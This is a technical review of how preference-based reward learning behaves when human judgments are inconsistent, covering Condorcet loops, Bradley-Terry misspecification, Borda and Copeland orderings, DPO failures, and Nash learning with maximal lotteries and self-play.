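Loops in the population itself arise only when several camps hold rankings that are rotated versions of each other. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of populations would have a loop if the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses were chosen at random. Real opinions aren't distributed at random, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

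### When opinions have more structure

Suppose A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long answer, and each annotator prefers answers closer to some ideal length. These *single-peaked* preferences cannot produce a loop. Nobody ranks the medium answer last, so everyone who prefers A to B must rank A first, B second and C third. If those people are a majority, a majority also prefers A to C, which rules out the loop in Condorcet's example. The same reasoning applied to C rules out the reverse loop. Condorcet's third annotator, who likes the long answer best and the medium one least, would be unusual in this setting.

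Single-peaked opinions can still produce percentages that no single reward fits. Suppose A is the shortest answer, B is longer, and C is the longest. If 60% of people prefer shorter answers and 40% prefer longer ones, then 60% prefer the shorter answer in every pair. But if 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 69% prefer A to C. The larger camp wins every comparison, so the majority preferences never form a loop, but one reward still cannot represent how divided the two camps are.

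Most prompts involve more than length, and loops become possible again when people weigh several qualities differently. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in graphic design. Two groups of five professional designers compared images that four models had made from the same brief. They judged nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 briefs for each. No individual designer's choices formed a loop, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have encouraged consistency.

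Even so, the five designers' majority preferences formed loops on 6% to 15% of briefs, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would form loops on 21%. The researchers drew samples of the same size from other datasets and found loops in 11% of samples for sushi, 15% for films and 6% for photo-style images.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the designers have a weak common ranking and do not divide into factions. Agreement on every criterion was well above chance, which is good evidence for a common ranking. The loop rates are weaker evidence against factions, because only four of the nine were significantly below the random rate, and two factions with exactly opposite rankings would produce no loops.

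Loops are probably also more common in a panel of five than they would be in a larger group. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined 10,354 nonpolitical polls. He found loops in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The larger polls may have been about different things, but we would expect this decline if many loops come from small samples.

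Loops are much more common when the "voters" are conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking the models. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a loop among three models. The search covered every set of three measures, which made it easier to find at least one loop per subject. Still, speed and accuracy often conflict, while people judging the same answer usually share some standards.

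### Loops that don't matter

A loop among poor responses may not affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first three form a loop with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but the fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. No reward can match every majority, but a reward that ranks the fourth response highest still correctly identifies the response that beats all the others.

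When five annotators rank four responses at random, the chance of a loop is 21%, but in about a third of those cases one response still beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that such a winner becomes less likely as responses are added. In the Luce model with bounded weights, the chance that any of n responses beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators, and close to 1/n for large odd panels. This theorem also assumes that the number of annotators stays fixed.

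Even without an overall winner, if there are no ties, the responses divide into tiers, and each response beats every response in the tiers below it. Each tier is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one loop. A reward can order the tiers correctly and misrank responses only within a tier. How useful this is depends on the size of the top tier, which in the worst case contains every response.

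### What the features discard and what no reward can reconcile

A loop causes trouble for a reward model only if the model can tell the responses in the loop apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) build a theory on this observation in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with a personal reward function. The population's probability p for a pair is the average of the annotators' probabilities, and it need not follow Bradley-Terry.

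The learned reward can be any function of the features φ, but responses with the same features must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues measure its *excess loss*, which is its expected logistic loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows p for every pair. They prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL(p, p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ, σ(reward gap))

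Here KL(p, q) is the extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. To get p_φ for a pair, we average p over all the pairs that the features cannot distinguish from it. Dong and colleagues call the first part the *embedding loss*, which measures what the features discard. The other part is the *agreement cost*, which measures how far the averaged probabilities are from anything a single reward could produce. The split is exact because the reward gives the same prediction for all pairs that the features cannot distinguish, so its loss on those pairs depends only on their average probability.

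They illustrate this with Condorcet's population and two yes-or-no features. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). With only the first feature, the model cannot distinguish A from C, so it must predict 50% for that pair even though two thirds of people prefer C. The comparisons with B also average out to 50%, because two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses but must fit the whole loop of majority preferences.

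The lowest achievable excess loss is about 0.038 with either one feature or two. (Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so a third of the draws pair a response with itself and add no loss.) With one feature, all of the excess is embedding loss. Adding the second feature exposes the conflict, so the excess becomes entirely agreement cost, but the fit doesn't get any worse.

Adding a fourth response shows where richer features do help. Suppose 90% of each camp in Condorcet's population rank D last and 10% rank it first:

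| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| D from the rest | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 |
| All four responses | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

One feature that identifies D removes most of the loss. Adding features that distinguish A, B and C does not reduce it further, because the population's preferences among them form a loop and the best reward still gives them equal scores.

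### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

The term e is the mean squared difference between p and p_φ. For the other term, we choose a margin δ and count only loops in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ. P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form such a loop as seen through the features, with each loop weighted by p_φ(1 − p_φ) for its most lopsided pair. The number ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the reward gap for a majority of 1/2 + δ.

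The loop term arises because the reward gaps around a loop sum to zero, while the log-odds sum to at least 3ℓ. The errors on the three pairs must therefore total at least 3ℓ, and the loss grows at least in proportion to the squares of these errors.

If each richer set of features keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, e can only fall or stay the same. P may rise or fall, but Dong and colleagues derive a lower limit on it that never falls as the features get richer. They conclude that features can be too rich as well as too poor, and that the best number of features depends on the dataset.

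This conclusion doesn't follow if the reward is fitted exactly to the population. A reward function can ignore extra features, so adding features doesn't rule out any reward that was available before, and the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Changes in the bound reveal little about changes in this loss. In the three-response example, going from one feature to two lowers the bound from 0.037 to 0.012, while the lowest achievable loss stays at 0.038.

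The bound's loop term is zero when the majorities have no loop, even if the log-odds don't add up. A Bradley-Terry model can also fit a population without a loop worse than one with a loop. In the 90/90/80 population, where 70% of people share a ranking, the lowest excess loss is about 0.040, slightly more than in Condorcet's example.

The bound also applies only to rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more extreme than p_φ on any pair. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best-fitting reward can violate it. For the 90/90/80 population, the best-fitting reward predicts 92% for A over C, but the true figure is 80%.

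### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues measured the two parts of the loss on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). They used pretrained language encoders to turn the text of each item in the real datasets into features. They then increased the number of feature dimensions and gave the same score to items that the features could not distinguish.

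Adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, as the theory predicts. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The same pattern appeared with DPO's implicit rewards in place of a separate reward model.

The rise in agreement cost is good evidence that finer features expose disagreement that coarser ones average away. The intermediate minimum is harder to interpret. With nested features and exactly fitted scores, the total could not have risen, so something else must have caused the increase. One possible cause is incomplete training, since the scores were fitted by gradient descent with shrinking steps. The DPO version did not refit the language model. It only averaged the model's existing implicit rewards within each group, and those averages need not be the best scores for the group.

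They also tested whether repeated training would find a good balance by itself. In each round, they fitted a reward and then made high-reward responses more common in the next round's data. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss increased. They prove that this process can settle only when every response that still appears has the same reward. That result doesn't require people to disagree. Even if everyone ranked the responses the same way, repeatedly favoring high-reward responses would eventually leave only the best ones, because nothing in the process keeps the model near its starting point.

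### Easier to fit, harder to reconcile

Richer features can do harm when the reward is fitted to a finite set of labels. Suppose we collect one label for each pair of responses, each time from a different random person in Condorcet's population. With only the first feature, A and C always tie, so the dataset is never separable. With both features, it is separable whenever the three labels form a ranking, which happens two thirds of the time.

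Any such ranking contradicts at least one majority. For example, the labels might be A over B, B over C, and A over C. If training on them continues until the model assigns 99% probability to A over B and to B over C, it assigns 99.99% to A over C, although two thirds of the population prefer C. The training loss is close to zero, but the model would predict new labels better if it gave all three responses the same reward. A model with poorer features that could not distinguish A from C could not have made this mistake.

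## What does the fitted reward mean when no reward fits?

Training produces a reward function even when none can reproduce the population's preferences. In that case the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Halbert White showed in 1982 that, under mild conditions, as the data grow, maximum-likelihood estimates for a misspecified model still converge to the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence.

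### The closest fit and its weights

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the details for preference pairs. They show that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training minimizes the

average over comparisons of KL(p, σ(reward gap))

where p is the population's preference probability for the pair. A pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons gets 10% of the weight.

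If the population is rationalizable, one reward brings every term to zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair eventually worsens it on another, and the weights determine which pairs the reward fits better. The weights come from how developers chose the pairs, so a different choice can change the best-fitting reward even if nobody's preferences change.

KL divergence also gives lopsided pairs more influence than close ones. Predicting 50% gives a divergence of 0.02 when the true figure is 60%, and 0.37 when it is 90%.

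### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Suppose each response has its own free score and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If we raise y's reward slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum, over the other responses z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

At the minimum this sum is zero for every response, so

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y, z)

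The right side is y's Borda score, the probability that people prefer y to a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is the fitted reward's prediction of that probability. If we also compare y with itself, the resulting tie changes both sides equally. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that penalizing large rewards changes the equation but keeps the Borda order.

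That order can differ from the majority's. Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Majorities prefer A to each rival, but the Borda scores are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. The best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C:

| Preference | Share of annotators | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
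| B over C | 100% | 82% |

There is no Condorcet cycle here, so a reward that ranked A above B above C would match every majority. Minimizing the logistic loss still puts B first, because B's unanimous win over C affects the loss more than A's two narrow wins. With β = 0.1, training a language model on this reward multiplies the odds of B against A by 21, even though 60% of the annotators prefer A.

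Without C, A would lead B by 0.41, so including C changes the winner from A to B even though nobody ranks C first. B is still a defensible choice, because no annotator ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability. They also report the standard criticism that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

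### Changing the comparisons changes the winner

The dependence on sampling is clearest in Condorcet's population, with its two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, every Borda score is 50% and the fitted rewards are equal. Comparing one pair ten times as often as the other two breaks the tie:

| Pair with ten times the comparisons | Fitted order |
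|---|---|
| None | All equal |
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

Oversampling the A–B pair gives rewards of 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. The many A–B labels pull A above B. C beats A and loses to B by the same majority, so its reward falls halfway between theirs. The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts two of the three majorities, whereas A, B, C would contradict only one.

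Developers could produce this imbalance unintentionally. If the starting model writes A and B each ten times as often as C, and developers sample both responses in each pair from it independently, A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C. How often the model wrote each response before preference training then helps determine which response the preference data favors.

Sampling also affects the fitted reward in populations without a loop. In the example with five annotators, A and B get equal rewards if they are compared twice as often as the other pairs, and A comes first if they are compared even more often. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) credit Noothigattu and colleagues (2020) with the first proof that uneven comparisons can make the fitted reward contradict a consistent majority ranking.

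### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often writes the same answer in several slightly different ways. Suppose the model adds a second version of C to Condorcet's three responses, and people have no preference between the two versions. Even if annotators compare every pair equally often, B is now compared with two responses that it usually beats, while A is compared with two that usually beat it. The added paraphrase makes B the winner, with a Borda score of 56%, compared with 50% for each version of C and 44% for A.

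Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards of the existing responses, and the duplicate gets nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property. They instead weight each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-identical versions of C split C's share, so the total influence of that answer stays about the same. They prove that the weighted fit is robust if similar responses get similar preference probabilities. In a case study with AI annotators and a single prompt, duplicates changed the standard reward much more than the weighted one.

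The weights depend on a measure of distance between texts. Two replies that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) but opposite meanings. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen measure of distance. The method replaces an accidental weighting with a deliberate one, which is an improvement if the distances reflect differences that people care about.

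### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each response has its own freely fitted score and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward at least respects unanimous preferences. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every other response, so y has the higher Borda score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

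Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four responses are enough for a failure. Here is an example of the same kind. Two thirds of annotators judge only by helpfulness and one third only by harmlessness. They compare every pair equally often, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two ratings, shifted so that response 1 gets zero:

| Response | Helpfulness (of 100) | Harmlessness (of 100) | Fitted reward |
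|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 61 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 90 | 20 | 0.87 |

Response 2 is better than response 1 on both ratings, so everyone prefers it, yet it gets a lower reward because the fitted reward has a negative weight on harmlessness and almost no weight on helpfulness.

This happens because the labels don't record the size of the differences. Two thirds of annotators prefer response 4 to response 3, and two thirds prefer response 3 to response 1, although the helpfulness gap is three times as large in the first pair. With free scores, the rewards would so be fairly evenly spaced. The harmlessness ratings are also evenly spaced but run in the opposite direction, so low harmlessness predicts the majority's choices better than high helpfulness does. The unanimous comparison can't correct this because responses 1 and 2 have nearly identical features,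 so their labels have little effect on the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They fix the class of rewards first and then choose the responses for the counterexample, which needs more responses when the class is more flexible. The theorems therefore don't show that a large network would fail on any particular dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

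Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often linear rewards reverse majority preferences in real rankings. Their data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. For each question, five people ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, with 768 features per statement. The linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalizes the linear reward for each majority preference it gets wrong or satisfies by too small a margin, reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively.

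Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore occur in real data, at least with linear rewards. The test favors the new method, though, because that method optimizes almost exactly what the test measures. Both methods were also scored on the comparisons they were fitted to, so the results don't show which would rank new statements better.

Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if at least two annotators have different tastes and the difference vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each vector, but covering every direction evenly may require new comparisons. Even then, the fitted reward can contradict consistent majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If there are two camps, a reward that follows the majority switches completely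 from one camp's taste to the other's as support passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

### DPO can reverse a preference that a true reward explains

Misspecification can also come from the language model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes that a true reward exists and that the Bradley-Terry model generates unlimited labels from it. DPO can still fail because a real language model can't adjust the probability of every response independently, and so can't express every implicit reward.

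Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model starts by giving them equal probabilities and has one adjustable parameter, θ. The probabilities are in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third.

The first response's reward should be 1 higher than the third's, and DPO can achieve this only by raising θ to 1/β. This also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = 10, its probability falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97, even though every label is sampled from the true preferences. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would lower θ instead, raising the average to 2.02.

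This result also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compared every pair equally often, DPO would lower θ and make the best response more likely. It moves θ the wrong way only if the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The example shows that this failure is possible, but a one-parameter model is far too simple to show that it is common in language models.

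Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the implicit reward during training. These variables can fit parts of the reward that the model can't act on. In the example, they can raise the first two responses by a shared amount and the third by a separate amount. All three true gaps then fit exactly when θ is −1/(2β), so the number of comparisons on each pair no longer affects the result. Reinforcement learning would also produce this θ when β is large. In their experiments on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

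### When does the reward follow majorities?

Xiao and colleagues argue that the conflict with majorities is less serious in practice, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if every pair among a prompt's responses has exactly one label, and each response's score can be set independently, the fitted order follows the labels whenever those labels form a ranking. A response that wins all its comparisons comes first. This holds because each response appears in the same number of comparisons, so its Borda score in the data is its share of wins.

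They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite the negative theorems. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. In the example with five annotators, if a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs, B wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a loop in the remaining 24%. A is the population's majority favorite, but B is the most likely winner. If one annotator labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, but the reward then represents only that person's ranking. If a network learns from many similar prompts, their labels average out and the reward follows the Borda order again.

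Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the same example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. With free scores and a complete set of comparisons, the method also respects unanimity. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already take majority votes before fitting, usually because they regard disagreement as noise.

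Taking majority votes discards information about how divided people are, since a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label. It also removes the contradictory labels that keep reward gaps finite. Nor does it fix the problem of duplicates, since in Condorcet's population with two versions of C, B beats two rivals and still comes first.

### Average utility and the sign estimator

Another possible target is the average of people's individual rewards, which economists call average utility. Unlike a majority vote, it gives more weight to people who care more. Suppose 70% of a population slightly prefer response A to B, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 10. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The average gap is 2.3 in B's favor, but A wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks A slightly above B.

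No method can correct this from the labels alone. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.05 would also choose A about 51.2% of the time, and in that population A does have the higher average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any learning method, there are populations whose average reward it gets wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows where the standard fit goes wrong for linear rewards. If the difference vectors follow a bell curve, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's personal weights, scaled down more for people whose choices are more predictable. The paper's formula implies that a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, which is milder than its conclusion that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. Compared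 with someone whose reward gaps are typically about 1, a person with preferences ten times as strong has about 1.9 times the influence, and so does a person with preferences a hundred times as strong.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, chooses the reward that contradicts the fewest labels and ignores the size of the reward gaps between responses. It recovers the order of average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every deviation from the average taste, the opposite deviation is equally common. A majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so matching the majority on each pair gives the correct order.

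Symmetry is a strong assumption, and the 70/30 population violates it. There the sign estimator would choose A, as the standard fit does. With free scores and equal comparisons, it would also choose the order A, B, C in the example with five annotators, because that order contradicts only 4 of the 15 labels. In general, the sign estimator is better described as following majorities than as measuring how much people care.

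The estimator's error also shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels rather than the usual four. Because minimizing the number of contradicted labels is NP-hard, Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training.

They tested the method on 200 simulated people, for whom GPT-4o-mini estimated preferences from real survey answers. Tastes in this population were not symmetric. With about 200,000 labels, the angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with this method. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. That angle is still large, and the "true" average came from linear rewards fitted to a language model's estimates. The experiment is good evidence that the loss function matters when tastes vary,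 but weaker evidence about how well the method would work with real annotators.

### Four readings of the fitted reward

People describe reward models in several ways, and each description calls for different evidence.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Estimate of a hidden value | Log-odds add up along chains, the reward stays the same under different sampling, and it agrees with an independent measure of the value |
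| Result of a vote | The annotators represent the intended population, developers chose the alternatives deliberately, and the order matches a known voting rule |
| Predictor of labels | Accurate and well-calibrated probabilities on new comparisons |
| Artefact of elicitation | The order changes when developers change the sampling, add paraphrases or reword the question |

The predictor reading has the firmest theoretical support. White's result guarantees that, with unlimited data and successful training, the fitted reward is the closest available predictor of labels on the comparisons people made. This holds even if people have no hidden values or consistent preferences. But the result gives no reason to maximize the reward, and it stops applying when a language model writes responses unlike the ones people compared.

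Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit is not enough to support the hidden-value reading, as a result from Pukdee and colleagues illustrates. Suppose developers use no annotators and instead draw each "preferred" response from a strong model and each "rejected" one, independently, from a weak model. The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. If the strong model apologizes in 60% of its replies and the weak one in 20%, an apology raises the reward by 1.79, although nobody judged whether apologizing was better. A good fit therefore needs support from a separate measure, such as whether higher-reward responses actually solve people's problems.

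Interpreting the fitted reward as the result of a vote is exact when each response has its own unconstrained score and all pairs are sampled equally often. In that case, the fit ranks responses as the Borda rule does. The interpretation is less apt for a reward model with limited features, which can give the higher score to a response that every annotator ranked lower. Even where the interpretation is accurate, it doesn't settle who should vote or which responses they should compare. Those questions matter most for contested topics, where a different group of annotators would produce a different result.

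Developers can test for artefacts without collecting new labels by refitting the reward with different weights on the same pairs. If one reward function in the class explains the population, the ranking of responses should change only because of sampling error and imperfect training. A larger change means that the original weights decided part of the result. Testing the effects of rewording and reordering requires new labels, and non-attitudes would make the answers especially sensitive to both. The ranking of clearly good responses above clearly bad ones may stay the same under all these changes, so an artefact in one part of the data doesn't make the whole reward meaningless.

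Some philosophers object to using preferences as a target even when people agree and the reward fits perfectly. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews this criticism, including an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues against what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human preferences as the standard for how AI should behave. People can prefer something because they are misinformed or have adapted to poor circumstances, and their choices can differ from what they say they value. For example, if every annotator wrongly believes that a professor accepts late work by email, they may all prefer a reply that leads the student to miss the real procedure.

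Li also distinguishes *thin* values, which give little indication of why something is good, from *thick* values, which include a description and a justification. A preference label is very thin because it doesn't show whether the annotator chose a reply for being honest, polite, or flattering. Asking annotators for their reasons would help separate these cases, though people's explanations can be unreliable.

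Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit each system's role and that the affected people work out together. A medical assistant, for example, would follow the standards of medical practice rather than the average preference of its users. The argument is strong where professional duties or other people's interests are at stake, but less pressing for choices such as the tone of a summary, where the user's preference may be most of what matters. Agreeing on norms requires a way to resolve disagreements, and Li warns that participatory methods can favor groups that have the resources to take part.

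## What can be learned instead of a single reward?

A single reward function has to put all the responses to a prompt in one order. Developers can avoid this by modelling the preference between each pair of responses directly, or by fitting several reward functions that represent different tastes.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first response. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains one on ordinary preference pairs with the same kind of loss as a reward model. A preference model can represent a Condorcet cycle because its predictions don't have to come from a difference in rewards. It takes more computation to use,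 since comparing every pair among 100 responses requires 100 scores from a reward model but 4,950 predictions from a preference model.

Nash learning trains a language model without a reward to maximize. The goal is a policy, meaning a probability for each response, that no other policy beats on average. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

With finitely many responses, a maximal lottery always exists. A policy's margin over another is the chance that people prefer its response minus the chance that they prefer the other's. Every policy ties with a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a margin above zero, and no opponent can keep every policy's margin below zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best margin a policy can guarantee equals the lowest limit an opponent can place on every policy's margin. Both are therefore zero, so some policy has a margin of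 at least zero against every opponent, which makes it a maximal lottery.

Suppose 60% of choices favor A over B, 70% favor B over C, and 80% favor C over A. The solution gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6:

| Opponent always gives | Chance that people prefer the lottery's response |
|---|---|
| A | 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 40% + 1/6 × 80% = 50% |
| B | 1/3 × 60% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/6 × 30% = 50% |
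| C | 1/3 × 20% + 1/2 × 70% + 1/6 × 50% = 50% |

An opponent that mixes its responses also gets 50%, because its result is an average of these three. In a loop of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 40, 60 and 20 percentage points. Only the ratios of the margins matter, so majorities of 55%, 60% and 65% would give the same lottery. Those smaller majorities could come from people with consistent rankings, but the original ones could not, because their average of 70% is above the two-thirds limit.

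A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would give B and C the same score, 0.41 above A. If the three responses start out equally likely, training on that reward with β = 0.1 reduces A's probability to under 1%. A policy that always gives B would win 60% of comparisons against the trained model. The lottery gives A a third of the probability, despite its having the lowest Borda score, because it is the only response that beats B.

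The lottery may give a poor answer. One time in six it gives C, although 70% of choices favor B over C. Any fixed answer has a similar problem here, since a majority prefers some alternative to it. But randomizing is harmful when different users need the same answer, for example about the deadline for an assignment. The lottery also depends only on how the responses compare with each other, so if all three are wrong, it always gives a wrong answer.

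Maximal lotteries handle exact duplicates better than a fitted reward does. If the model writes two identical copies of C, the copies share C's probability of 1/6 and the other probabilities stay the same. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

### When the solution is a mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a mixture of responses if and only if no response beats every other by a majority. If one response does beat every other, the only solution is to give it every time, even if majority preferences among the rest form a loop. A mixture always includes at least three responses, because with only two, the one the majority prefers would beat the mixture.

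The mixture draws only from the top tier, whose members beat every response outside it, but may leave some members out. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses lie on a single loop, and the solution assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

Mixing comes from the loop and has little to do with the size of any minority, so the claim that it preserves minority preferences seems too generous. With two responses and a 51% majority, the solution always gives the majority's choice.

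Developers usually add a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that the solution then satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(P(y, π)/β)

where P(y, π) is the chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides, so this is a condition to satisfy rather than a formula to evaluate. Since P lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), about 22,000 when β = 0.1. DPO has no such limit on unanimous labels.

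The penalty also changes the solution. In the 60/70/80 loop, if the three responses start out equally likely, β = 0.1 gives probabilities of 24%, 48% and 28%, compared with 33%, 50% and 17% without the penalty.

Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO, the squared-loss alternative to DPO, can make the same average update as self-play, where the model trains against itself. This happens when the current model generates both responses in each pair and a preference model labels them. The minimum of this online IPO loss is the solution with the KL penalty.

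### Why self-play goes in circles

Without the penalty, a simple form of self-play multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηP(y, π)) at every step, where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the 60/70/80 loop starts from equal probabilities, B and C each beat the model 53% of the time at first, so both become more common. B then gains at C's expense. Once B is common enough, A gains on B, then C gains on A, and the cycle starts again.

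We can show that these steps never bring the model closer to the lottery p*. One step changes the KL divergence of p* from the model by

log(average of e^(ηP(y, π)) over the model's responses) − η × (average of P(y, π) over p*'s responses)

The last term is η/2, because p* ties with every policy in this loop. The logarithm is at least η/2, because the model ties with itself and the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent. So the divergence never falls, and it grows unless the model is already at the solution.

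The average of all the models produced during training does converge if the steps are small enough. But using that average takes a lot of memory, because developers have to store many language models and pick one at random for each response. They would prefer *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final model itself approaches the solution.

Wang and colleagues obtain this by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy, called the magnet. With small enough steps, self-play then converges to the solution of the penalized game. A bound on the remaining distance is multiplied by 1/(1 + ηβ) at each step, so it halves about every 70 steps if η and β are both 0.1. The penalty shifts this solution away from the original game's, so the method moves the magnet to the new solution and repeats the process. Each new solution is strictly closer to the original game's.

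For the 60/70/80 loop with β = 0.1, solving each penalized game exactly gives:

| Magnet moves | A | B | C | KL divergence of p* from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.087 |
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 28% | 0.042 |
| 2 | 24% | 56% | 19% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 28% | 57% | 15% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 33% | 54% | 13% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 36% | 50% | 14% | 0.003 |

The model still circles the solution, but the divergence roughly halves each time the magnet moves. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of magnets converges, though their theorem gives a convergence rate only for the steps between moves. In practice, they move the magnet after a fixed number of steps and store one extra model. The proofs assume that training can adjust response probabilities freely, so they are only a guide for a real language model.

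In their main experiment, they trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to respond safely. GPT-4o compared its responses with those of the starting model:

| Training | Better | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of self-play | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Two rounds | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
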